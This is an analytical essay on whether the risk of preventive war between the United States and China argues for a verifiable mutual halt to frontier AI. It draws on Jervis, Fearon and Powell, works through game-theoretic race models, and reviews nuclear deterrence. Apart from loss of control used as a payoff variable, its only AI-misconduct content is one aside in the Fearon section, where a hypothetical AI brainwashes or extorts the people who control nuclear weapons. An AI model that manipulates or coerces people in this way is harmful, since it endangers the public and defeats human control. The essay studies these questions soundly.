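# Avoiding great-power war as a reason for a mutual halt to AI development

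## The ideas from the study of war that the argument uses

American and Chinese companies build the world's most capable AI systems, and both governments want the lead. Some researchers think this rivalry could lead to war, and partly for that reason they propose that the two countries agree to stop advancing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman made a case of this kind in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). Most of the ideas in the argument come from political scientists who wrote about navies, nuclear missiles and oil.

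According to the argument, a country with far better AI than anyone else might become able to permanently overpower its rivals. A rival that expected this would have reason to attack while it still could. The leader could promise to behave well afterwards, but nobody could enforce the promise. If both countries stopped developing AI, and each could check that the other had stopped, that reason to attack would largely disappear.

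The argument depends on how much governments fear each other's future power and whether they could verify a halt, not on whether AI would escape human control. Even if every AI system did exactly what its owners wanted, a rival would still be afraid, and might be more afraid, since an obedient system is a more usable weapon than an erratic one. A person convinced that advanced AI would turn on its makers could still reject the argument, perhaps because they thought nuclear weapons would restrain any country that led in AI.

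### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all of them. A decisive advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on rivals without fearing retaliation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its adversaries, uses a stricter definition, which also requires that the holder can keep its lead indefinitely. The difference matters because a rival that expects to catch up in a few years has less reason to fight now.

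Second-strike capability is the ability of a country's nuclear forces to survive an attack and retaliate. Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained how second-strike capability produces strategic stability. Neither side can protect its cities, but neither has a reason to attack, because the attacker would be destroyed in return. A decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival would therefore have to include a way to limit its retaliation, either by destroying its weapons before launch or by defending against them.

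A preventive attack uses force or sabotage now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, such as bombing a data centre that might produce superintelligence in two years. A preemptive attack is made because the other side's attack seems imminent, such as bombing aircraft that are fuelling for a raid. Writers on AI sometimes confuse the two terms. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns of "pre-emptive war" to keep an adversary from reaching superintelligence, but in the strict sense that would be preventive war. The case for a halt is mainly about preventive attack.

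### The security dilemma

The security dilemma is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis illustrated it with the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. Other countries had to plan for what it could do, whatever the British intended.

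How severe the dilemma is depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether outsiders can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If defence is easier and defensive weapons are recognisable, as fortresses and fixed guns are, every state can be reasonably safe at once. If attack is easier and the weapons look alike, states that want only to keep what they have will arm like aggressors, and crises tend to turn into wars. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to this worst case, largely because its leaders wrongly believed that attackers had the advantage.

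A race for decisive advantage looks like the worst case too. A model that writes software for a bank may also be good at finding holes in a rival's military networks, so outsiders learn little about a country's intentions from seeing it train one. And waiting is dangerous if the winner can overpower the rest, though this assumes that a decisive advantage is possible. If nuclear retaliation remains secure, the position is much closer to the one Jervis described for the Cold War, where a state could ignore most of what the other side built.

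According to Jervis, the strongest driver of the dilemma is the harm a state would suffer if it held back and the other side did not. States that can survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence before they react. He gave the example of the American dispute over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead made catastrophe all but certain. People who disagree about an AI race today often disagree about whether a country could survive a rival's lead. Jervis added that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may not match their actual vulnerability.

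Even governments that would all prefer restraint can fail to achieve it. Jervis illustrated this with Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. Hunters who stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts the others will stay goes for the rabbit. If the stag is a mutual halt and the rabbit is a race, this is what some writers on AI call a trust dilemma.

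Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, doubted that a coordination problem alone could explain a war. Two governments can talk to each other, so he found it far-fetched that they would fail to settle on the outcome both prefer if nothing else stood in the way.

### The commitment problem

Fearon's doubt came from a more general puzzle. Both sides lose something by fighting, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer to war. Suppose two states have even odds in a war over a province worth 100, and each would lose 20 in the fighting, whoever wins. Each can expect 50 minus 20, or 30, from war, so both would be better off with any of the many divisions that give each more than 30. The security dilemma explains why states arm and distrust each other, but not what stops them from finding one of these divisions.

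Fearon gave two main answers. The first is that states may hide or exaggerate their strength, which can lead their rivals to misjudge what settlement they would accept. This could easily happen with AI. The LessWrong author points out that satellite images help outsiders estimate a data centre's capacity but reveal much less about the algorithms running inside. The second answer is the commitment problem, on which the case for a halt mostly rests. A deal that both sides would prefer to war can collapse because one side will later have a reason to break it and nobody will be able to enforce it.

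Suppose A is growing stronger and B is not. A wants to avoid a war while it is still weak, so it offers B good terms both now and later. But both can see that once A is strong, it can demand more and B will have to give way. B may therefore prefer to fight at once, while its odds are better. On this account, B fears the peace it would later have to accept, and need not expect A to attack. Fearon's example was the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of so much oil would have given it a great deal of bargaining power.

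In Fearon's model, the states distrust each other even though each knows exactly what the other wants and neither is especially greedy. So in diplomacy over AI, hotlines and regular talks can clear up misunderstandings, which helps with the security dilemma, but they do much less about a rival whose incentives will change once it is stronger.

The outbreak of war in 1914 gives the idea some support. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for being left alone, but such a promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was hardly worth making. Fearon thought this preventive logic made Germany much more willing to risk a war, though he did not think it produced the war by itself.

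Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, put the mechanism into a general form. The weaker state, which expects to become stronger, has to buy off its rival. It can hand over everything available in the current period. For the future it can credibly promise only what is left after subtracting whatever it will then be able to take by force, because it would never accept less than that. If this total is smaller than what the rival can get by fighting now, the rival fights. Write M for the value a state can secure by fighting, V for the total value of everything in dispute, present and future, and δ for the weight the states give to next period's payoffs. War follows when

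δM_A(next period) − M_A(now) > V − [M_A(now) + M_B(now)].

The left side is the shift in power towards A. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the value the two states together preserve by not fighting.

The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size, because the condition compares the surplus with the shift in a single period. Powell discusses a related result of Fearon's about states that bargain over territory. If each small concession changes the military balance only slightly, the states can keep adjusting and never fight. War becomes possible when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the balance sharply. The case for a halt is therefore stronger if AI would increase power suddenly than if the same gains would arrive over decades.

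Powell also showed that preemptive war can work in the same way. When striking first gives a large advantage, a state that keeps talking gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. Fearon thought preventive motives were more common in practice than preemptive ones. He cited the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

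### A worked example

Two states, A and B, are in dispute over stakes worth 100 this year and 900 over all later years. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning everything. Fighting also reduces what B ends up with by c, whoever wins. B believes there is a probability q that A will gain a decisive advantage if they stay at peace, which would leave B none of the later 900. Otherwise B gets half of it, 450.

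War is worth 500 − c to B. To value peace, take the best offer A can make. It can concede the whole of this year's 100, but it cannot bind itself about the later years. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 + 450(1 − q), which is 550 − 450q. Attack pays when 500 − c is greater than this, or

c < 450q − 50.

| B's belief q | Most that peace can be worth to B | Attack pays if war costs B less than |
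|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 325 | 175 |
| 0.1 | 505 | never pays |

The 50 in the formula is B's gain from A's concession, since B gets 100 this year instead of the 50 it would get from an even split. When q is below one ninth, the right-hand side is negative, so B would not attack even if war cost it nothing.

This is a numerical example of Powell's condition. Leaving aside its own war costs, A can secure 500 by fighting today. Next year it can expect 900 if the advantage arrives and 450 if it does not, which averages 450 + 450q. A's position therefore improves by 450q − 50, and B attacks if that improvement is greater than c, the amount that peace would save.

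The split between 100 now and 900 later also matters, because the more of the value lies in the future, the less A can offer today to make up for it. Patell and Guest raise a similar difficulty for promises backed by money. If powerful AI brought enormous economic growth, sums that look large now might look trivial later.

The most important omission is that an attack may fail to stop the rival's programme. Suppose B wins the war, but with probability f A's programme survives somewhere or A rebuilds it, and it then delivers the decisive advantage anyway. War is now worth only 500 − 450f − c, and attack pays when

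c < 450(q − f) − 50.

With q at 1 and f at 0.5, the largest loss B would accept from a war falls from 400 to 175. If f is as high as q, B never gains by attacking. A real attack might also be a limited raid or an act of sabotage, in which neither side wins everything. That could bring smaller losses than a war, but it might only gain the attacker some time, and it could still lead to a war.

Nuclear weapons affect this calculation in two ways. If A can retaliate, c may be larger than anything B could hope to win. If B's own second-strike forces are safe from whatever A builds, A never gets a decisive advantage and q stays low. James Fearon has more recently argued that AI would not end nuclear deterrence.

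The example also gives a stronger motive for war than Powell's own model of preventive war does. In his model, fighting always destroys something, so even a state certain to win will leave its rival a share to avoid a war. Very patient states that start from even odds fight only if war would destroy less than a third of the value in dispute, however far power then shifts. In the example, B at q = 1 would accept losses of up to 400, four fifths of what it could expect to win. The difference comes mostly from the example's assumption that a decisive advantage leaves the loser with nothing. If that assumption is wrong, the whole argument is a good deal weaker.

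B can also race, steal the technology or look for allies, and each of these may lower q without a war. The formula also doesn't predict when wars will happen. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, replied that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is much like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

### Why belief matters, and what a halt would change

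q is B's belief, which may not match what A's engineers can do. Patell and Guest think it "not at all clear" that AI could confer a decisive advantage, but they argue that the risk of preventive action may rise anyway if adversaries see American AI as a severe enough threat. The LessWrong author puts the chance that a country alone with superintelligence would gain such an advantage at more than 50 per cent. Governments may disagree at least as widely as these writers do.

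Patell and Guest list three things an adversary might doubt: that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use one to threaten the adversary's survival. In the example, q is roughly the chance that all three are true. If B gives each an even chance and treats them as independent, q is 0.125, and attacking is worthwhile for B only if its losses from war would be less than about 6. If B puts each at 0.9, q is about 0.73 and the limit rises to about 278. Moderate changes in several beliefs at once can therefore move B from almost no interest in attacking to serious interest.

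A halt works on the second of these beliefs by making B think it less likely that A is about to gain a decisive advantage. It leaves open whether AI could give such an advantage and what A would do with one. Similarly, in Fearon's model, a rising state can gain by limiting its own new strength, because it may then avoid being attacked. He saw an example in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a power that gained territory was expected to let others make matching gains.

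B does not have to be certain that A has stopped. If B would lose 100 from war, attacking is no longer worthwhile once q falls to one third. But q will fall only as far as B can check what A is doing, and it would rise again if B suspected a secret programme. Jervis argued along these lines that, although no inspection system can guarantee that a state will not turn aggressive later, inspection can ease immediate fears and give warning of danger. That may be enough for states that would cooperate if they expected the other to.

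These beliefs depend partly on the size of the lead, and estimates of it varied in late 2026. A Mozilla report in September put Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, about four months behind the American frontier (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). On 27 November, Ahmed wrote that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026). The two governments agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they would cooperate on AI's risks while continuing to compete (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

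## The "Manhattan Trap" paper and its claim that rivals would rather halt than race

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for AGI. Earlier that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had written that superintelligence would give a military advantage perhaps comparable only with that of nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, answered that such a race would defeat its own purpose.

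In "The Manhattan Trap", Katzke and Futerman try to show that two beliefs held by supporters of a race count against racing. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman defend neither belief. Someone who thinks superintelligence would bring no decisive military advantage can reject their conclusion, but then lacks the usual reason for wanting to race.

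"The Manhattan Trap" says that to give a country a decisive advantage, new AI systems would have to blunt a rival's nuclear retaliation. They would also have to bring a very fast leap in capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual gains.

### How a race could provoke an attack

Katzke and Futerman start from the strategic stability that second-strike forces provide. They cite a 1990 joint statement in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave priority to weapons that could survive a first strike. They add that Chinese strategists write about an "asymmetric strategic stability" that depends on each side remaining vulnerable to the other. An American superintelligence that could disable China's nuclear forces would leave only China vulnerable. Chinese leaders would have to act before the American project succeeded, because afterwards they would have no deterrent. They might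 therefore attack data centres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman call this a preemptive attack, though strictly speaking it would be preventive.

Katzke and Futerman accept that attacking the United States could be suicidal for China, since full nuclear retaliation would threaten it about as much as an American superintelligence would. But China could choose a more limited attack, such as a cyberattack, a conventional strike or even a tactical nuclear strike, and Washington might not escalate because it would also want to avoid a nuclear war. They think non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, because Chinese leaders might expect a milder response. A shorter version of the argument, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), says China would have to choose between permanent subordination and military action,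 which it might try to keep below the threshold for full retaliation.

Some invented numbers illustrate when such a strike would be tempting. Suppose Chinese leaders think the American project has a 60 per cent chance of success and that a limited strike would halve that chance. Suppose they also think a nuclear war would be as bad as living under an American superintelligence, and assign each a loss of 100. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of 60. A strike has an expected loss of 30 if the conflict stays limited and 100 if it escalates, so striking is better if the chance of escalation is below about 43 per cent.

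That result depends heavily on treating subordination and nuclear war as equally bad. If Chinese leaders thought subordination was half as bad as nuclear war, they would accept only an 18 per cent chance of escalation, and if they thought it was a tenth as bad, about 3 per cent. Governments have sometimes chosen submission over destruction, as Japan's did in 1945. So the argument is weaker if Chinese leaders think they could tolerate American dominance, even if they would hate it.

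The evidence that China would strike is thin. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that Chinese policy is hard to predict. They quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wanted democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991". A Chinese planner could reasonably find that alarming. They also cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is some evidence that people playing a losing government find such attacks plausible, but players don't have to live with the consequences.

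China could also steal the technology instead of attacking the project. If American secrets leak, the United States loses its lead. If it guards the project well enough to prevent theft, China has fewer alternatives to force. Tight security would probably also mean concentrating the work in a few places, which would be easier to destroy.

The argument still has a timing problem. A decisive advantage has to arrive suddenly, or rivals will catch up, but China would need warning to launch a preventive attack. Both can be true only if China can see the project coming and is willing to attack before capability jumps. Chinese leaders would then be risking war on a forecast, and they would have to find it convincing even though they may never have seen a superintelligent system work.

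Katzke and Futerman also warn that people could lose control of a hastily built superintelligence, and that whoever did control it could overturn democracy at home.

### Three ways a race might stay peaceful

Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the United States could race without a serious risk of war if China did not understand what superintelligence meant, if the United States could hide its progress, or if China thought it had a good chance of winning. They do not find any of these possibilities very reassuring.

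If Chinese leaders did not understand superintelligence, they would have no reason to attack, but they would have no reason to race either. The United States would then lose its motive for racing, which was to beat China. This is a good answer to someone who wants to race only because China is racing, but a weaker one to someone who expects China to understand superintelligence in three years and wants the United States to have built it by then.

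"The Manhattan Trap" argues that the project would be too large to keep secret. Foreign intelligence services could watch its electricity use, its supply chains and the movements of its researchers, and even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. China probably would learn that a large project existed, but it would have more trouble learning how close the project was to success, because satellites reveal little about algorithms. An uncertain rival might wait too long to attack, or attack a project that was still years from producing anything.

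The most interesting possibility is that China thinks it can win, because it brings two common arguments for racing into conflict. Supporters of a race often say that a large lead would give the United States time to slow down near the end and make its systems safe. But a large lead would also make China lose hope of winning and consider an attack. If the race is close enough to keep China hopeful, the United States has no time to slow down. Late-2026 estimates that put Chinese models four to nine months behind could support either reading. A government that expects one sudden leap may see nine months as a hopeless gap, while one that expects steady progress may see it as trivial.

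The list leaves out a rival that understands the danger, can see the project, expects to lose and still does not attack. It might think that a strike would fail or that the Americans would rebuild. In the previous section's worked example, the same doubt more than halved the losses that B would accept from a war. Katzke and Futerman say that an adversary might strike if it thought it could destroy enough to remove the American lead, but they don't examine how many programmes a strike could set back that far.

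The exceptions also make the argument hard to test. Companies in the United States and elsewhere openly say they are trying to build AGI, and the United States and China have not gone to war over it. Katzke and Futerman could say that China is not yet convinced or still expects to catch up. Someone else could just as easily say that nuclear deterrence is strong enough to prevent such a war.

### A trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma?

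Katzke and Futerman think the race between the two countries is a trust dilemma, like the stag hunt, in which a country races only if it expects the other to race. Many supporters of a race see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. They would therefore agree that the race is dangerous but say that it is unavoidable.

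The difference comes down to one payoff. The table shows what a country gets from each combination, on an arbitrary scale.

| | The other country halts | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| This country halts | 4 | 0 |
| This country races | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Suppose a country gets 4 if both countries halt, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it halts alone. It then halts if it is sure its rival will halt, and races if it is sure its rival will race. If it is unsure, let p be the chance that the rival halts. Halting is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so halting is better when p exceeds 2/3.

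Now suppose racing alone is worth 5. If the rival halts with probability p, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is always more than the 4p from halting. The country would race even if it were certain that its rival would halt, so better inspections would no longer help.

A trust dilemma can also be nearly as hard to escape as a prisoner's dilemma. If the payoff for racing alone is 3.9, each country must be more than 95 per cent sure that the other will halt before it will do so itself. If that payoff is only 1, 40 per cent is enough. Katzke and Futerman's example uses much more favourable numbers: 10 for a joint halt, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for halting alone. (Their table fits their text only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell.) With those payoffs, a country should halt if it thinks the chance of its rival halting is more than one in nine,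 which is why they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But the whole dispute is about which numbers are right, and theirs are only an example.

"The Manhattan Trap" assigns a low payoff to racing alone mainly because a country that cares about survival gains little by winning and risks a great deal by trying. In the paper's example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that wants to minimise the chance of the worst outcome would build in this case, but would hold back if an agreement could bring the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 per cent.

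In this example, the American government values winning only because it keeps China from winning. That follows from the assumption that states care above all about survival, and it makes a trust dilemma much easier to reach. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991" to explain why China would be afraid, but the phrase also describes a prize that some people want for its own sake. It is evidence that some influential Americans might prefer winning alone to a joint halt.

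Even a government that cared only about survival might prefer to win the race if it expected a halt to break down. Aschenbrenner argues that if the race is tight, any arms control arrangement around superintelligence would be "extremely unstable" because a breakout would be too easy and too tempting (quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post). A halt would then have its own commitment problem, and winning would look like the only lasting protection.

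The risk of war lowers the expected payoff of racing alone. Suppose that payoff is 5 if nobody interferes, and that an attack by the rival would reduce it to 0. If racing alone brings an attack with a probability of one in five, it is worth 4 on average, the same as a joint halt. Any greater risk turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. If an attack would lead to a war worth −5 to the racing country, a risk of just over one in ten is enough. The argument from war can therefore hold even if an attack is unlikely, provided that governments believe racing alone carries a risk of about this size and dislike war enough.

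Halting alone would also be less disastrous for a country that could sometimes stop a cheating rival by force. If the payoff for halting alone rises from 0 to 1, and the payoff for racing alone is 3, the confidence the country needs that its rival will also halt falls from two thirds to one half.

Katzke and Futerman go too far when they suggest that two governments could trust each other once each had shown it was rational. Joint racing is also a stable outcome in a trust dilemma. A rational government will race if it thinks the other is about to, and it may think so because it suspects the other fears the same thing about it. Their claim that inspection can change what each side expects is more defensible.

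Fearon doubted that a coordination problem alone could explain a war, and the same doubt applies here. If Washington and Beijing seriously discussed a halt, had a reasonable way to verify it and still failed to agree, that would suggest at least one of them would rather try to win than halt.

### Models of the race, and whether they count war

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND, worked out a general condition for each kind of game. Two countries choose between a baseline approach to AGI and an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. Exactly one of them will get there first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries accelerate, if

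(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

A is the value of being first and B the value of being second. The chance that a country on the baseline approach comes first when its rival accelerates is x, which is always less than one half. The 0.5 is each country's chance of coming first when both make the same choice, and c is the harm that both countries suffer if either accelerates. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating against a rival on the baseline approach, and the right side is the harm it brings on itself by doing so.

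Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20 and x is 0.25. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 75 per cent, a gain of 0.25 × 80, or 20. If c is less than 20, both countries accelerate. If c is 30, caution is also stable, as long as each country thinks the other is more than two thirds likely to be cautious. If c is 100, that threshold falls to one in five. This supports the claim that verification doesn't need to be as reliable when racing is more dangerous.

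Abraham and colleagues partly account for war by listing instability between great powers, along with misuse and loss of control, among the things that c could include. But c applies only when AGI arrives, which always happens in the model. The model therefore leaves out preventive attacks, which come earlier and are meant to stop AGI from arriving at all. It also leaves out a halt, since a country on the baseline approach is still building AGI, only more carefully. The result is better evidence about an agreement to slow down than about an agreement to stop.

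When one country in this model is sure that the other will accelerate, c no longer affects its decision. It will suffer that cost either way, so it may as well try to come first. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a model on this point. Suppose an AGI costs 10 to deploy and has a 50 per cent chance of being safe. A safe one is worth 50 to the country that deploys it first and nothing to the other, while an unsafe one costs each country 100. Deploying first is then worth 25 − 50 − 10, or −35, and coming second is worth −50, so the country deploys even though it expects a loss. If the catastrophe costs 1,000 instead, the two figures become −485 and −500, and the country still deploys because the difference is still 15.

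Abraham and colleagues find that a large enough shared catastrophe makes caution stable, while Tan finds that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. They disagree because Abraham and colleagues start when both sides can still choose, while Tan starts with a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will go ahead. On Tan's account, a halt becomes much harder to reach once each government expects the other to succeed eventually. A shared catastrophe can even speed up the race if each country thinks its own engineers are more careful, because coming first then looks responsible.

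Tan defines catastrophe as an AGI escaping control and does not count war. But his reasoning suggests that war could restrain governments in a way that accidents may not. He points out that nuclear deterrence works because a country that holds back stays safe, and finds that losses which fall only on the country that deploys first do slow the race. In the example, any such loss above 15 would be enough. A strike on the leader's data centres would impose this kind of loss, since the leader could expect to avoid it by stopping. A government might therefore take the risk of attack more seriously than a larger danger it felt unable to escape.

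*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to modelling a halt. Each of its two countries either races to superintelligence or pauses to make its work completely safe. A country that races and wins faces a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from surveys of AI researchers. The main variable, C, is how bad losing control would be, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. The result also depends on how far one country is ahead, how much of the prize the winner keeps, and how uncertain everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence.

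The paper's formulas give three ranges of C for two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty. Both countries race if C is below about 1.6, face a trust dilemma between 1.6 and 8.9, and pause whatever the other does above 8.9. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, the limits fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty in a winner-takes-all race lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither side can be confident that a sprint would succeed.

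Uneven races are more worrying. When the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both pause, and C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the country behind races. The leader would probably win anyway and does not want to risk a catastrophe, while the follower sees racing as its only chance to win. This gives an American government considering a pause a reason to insist that China be bound by it too.

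Roussel and colleagues do not count war among the harms in their model, since C covers only the loss of control. The pause they model also ends with a winner. In the winner-takes-all version, a country that pauses and then loses gets nothing, even though everyone has behaved safely, so it would still have the motive for preventive war that a halt is meant to remove. Their finding that self-interest can favour a pause therefore applies much less to rivals who fear each other than to people who fear accidents.

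The LessWrong post reaches a similar result with simpler arithmetic, scoring a joint halt as 0 and comparing it with racing alone. If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a 10 per cent chance of losing control is enough to make the race a trust dilemma. If the two are equal in size, it takes a 50 per cent chance. The post is partly a response to the writer Hunter Ash, who had claimed that deterrence could not work unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". The post does not count war either, but war can be added to the same calculation. If racing alone carried a 5 per cent chance of a disastrous war and a separate 5 per cent chance of losing control, and each was nine times as bad as winning was good, the two risks together would be about enough to make the race a trust dilemma.

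*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, deals most directly with attack and is the least encouraging of these models. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds destabilising "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI or the spread of the technology to others.

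This complicates Katzke and Futerman's argument that the danger of attack would make governments want a halt. The two views can both be partly right, because the ability to strike makes racing more dangerous for the leader but also gives each country a weapon against the other. A government that fears a strike may agree to stop, or it may harden its data centres and prepare to strike first. Which it does probably depends on whether it is offered a halt it could verify.

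The two RAND papers also differ on the effect of repeated interaction. In Root's game, repetition makes competition worse. Abraham and colleagues find that it can reduce competition, because a country that accelerates today may provoke its rival into accelerating from then on. This threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and when both countries do better in the meantime by being cautious than by racing each other. If AGI seems close, little time is left to punish a country that accelerates. By this reasoning, a halt agreed early would be easier to sustain than one agreed at the last moment.

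### Whether leaders want what their citizens want

These models all treat a country as a single player, but a few people would make the decision, and they might value winning more than everyone else does. In the table above, racing alone could be worth 3 to most citizens and 5 to the president or general secretary. The citizens would then be in a trust dilemma while their leaders were in a prisoner's dilemma, so the leaders would race even if they were sure the other side had stopped.

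A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gave one reason to think so. Building superintelligence quickly could let an individual leader live more or less indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The post's author replied that most decision-makers in government do not take life extension into account, though the heads of AI companies might. The commenter answered that leaders would start thinking about it at about the same time as they started taking extinction seriously, since both follow from believing that superintelligence is possible. If that is right, a campaign to convince leaders of the dangers of superintelligence might also convince some of them that it is worth having.

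Roussel and colleagues mention a more ordinary version of the problem. An American president faces an election every four years, and the ruling party may choose whatever helps it stay in power, even if pausing would be better for the country in the long run.

Katzke and Futerman's own warning about concentrated power strengthens the objection. They argue that the few people in control of a superintelligence could dominate every other institution in the country. That gives most citizens a reason to halt, but it may give someone who expects to be among those few a reason to race.

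A leader might prefer a halt partly because they can't be sure of controlling the AI their own country builds. Katzke and Futerman say that control might fall to a company, the head of the project or part of the security services, and that a coup would become much easier. A president or general secretary might therefore fear a successful project at home almost as much as one abroad. This would probably matter less to a ruler who already had a firm grip on the army and security services.

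The risk of war also affects leaders differently depending on the kind of war they expect. A nuclear exchange would threaten them and their families along with everyone else. In a limited strike on data centres, they would mostly lose money and time, and some might even gain support at home after being attacked.

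## James Fearon's case that AI would not end nuclear deterrence

The argument from war works only if a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival is possible, or if governments believe it is. James Fearon, whose 1995 account of the commitment problem underlies much of that argument, thinks AI is unlikely to give any country such an advantage. He explains why in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

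Fearon uses "AGI" loosely, for anything from today's language models to superintelligence, and he means his argument to cover all of it. He accepts that AI could change armies and economies a great deal, but he doubts it would make it much easier to take large amounts of territory from a nuclear state or to coerce one over its vital interests.

Fearon also complains that people in this debate assume a superintelligence could do anything the laws of physics allow. If so, he argues, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on AI everywhere. Racing would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. He prefers to ask what a superintelligence would struggle to do. For example, it could not predict the result of a coin toss that a general makes in private to choose a line of attack. He makes an exception for AI that could brainwash or extort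 the people who control a country's nuclear weapons. He isn't sure what anyone could do about that, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five biggest problems.

### Why wealth and armies would not be enough

Fearon draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling's idea that nuclear weapons changed war by letting a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. His example is North Korea, whose population is less than half of South Korea's, 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it was allied with another great power. Now its own weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads and a vastly larger economy, but it still hasn't been able to make North Korea stop its nuclear programme. If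 AI made one country enormously rich, that country would face the same limit in dealing with any nuclear-armed rival.

Fearon compares past wars between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the result. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can outbid the stronger if it cares more about the outcome.

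Nuclear deterrence protects a country's survival better than its influence. Few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a lost export market. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", which would leave it intact. Weapons that might give subnuclear dominance include advanced drones and a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. Fearon thinks new ways of hurting a population from a distance would only add to a situation in which each side already holds the other hostage. But he accepts that AI might help a country seize marginal territory, as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh.

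A large lead in AI might still bring the kind of bargaining power that Fearon thought Kuwait's oil would have given Iraq. A rival that was safe from invasion could still expect to lose most disputes that were not worth a nuclear war. It would then have reason to worry about falling behind, but much less reason to attack than if it expected to lose everything.

### Finding every weapon at once

To escape retaliation, a country would have to destroy its rival's weapons before launch, block the launch order, or shoot down the missiles. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed these routes in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. They had previously written about AI and nuclear deterrence for *Foreign Affairs*.

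Submarines are probably the hardest target. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of sea. Water blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Missing even one submarine could be disastrous, since it can carry as many as 200 warheads.

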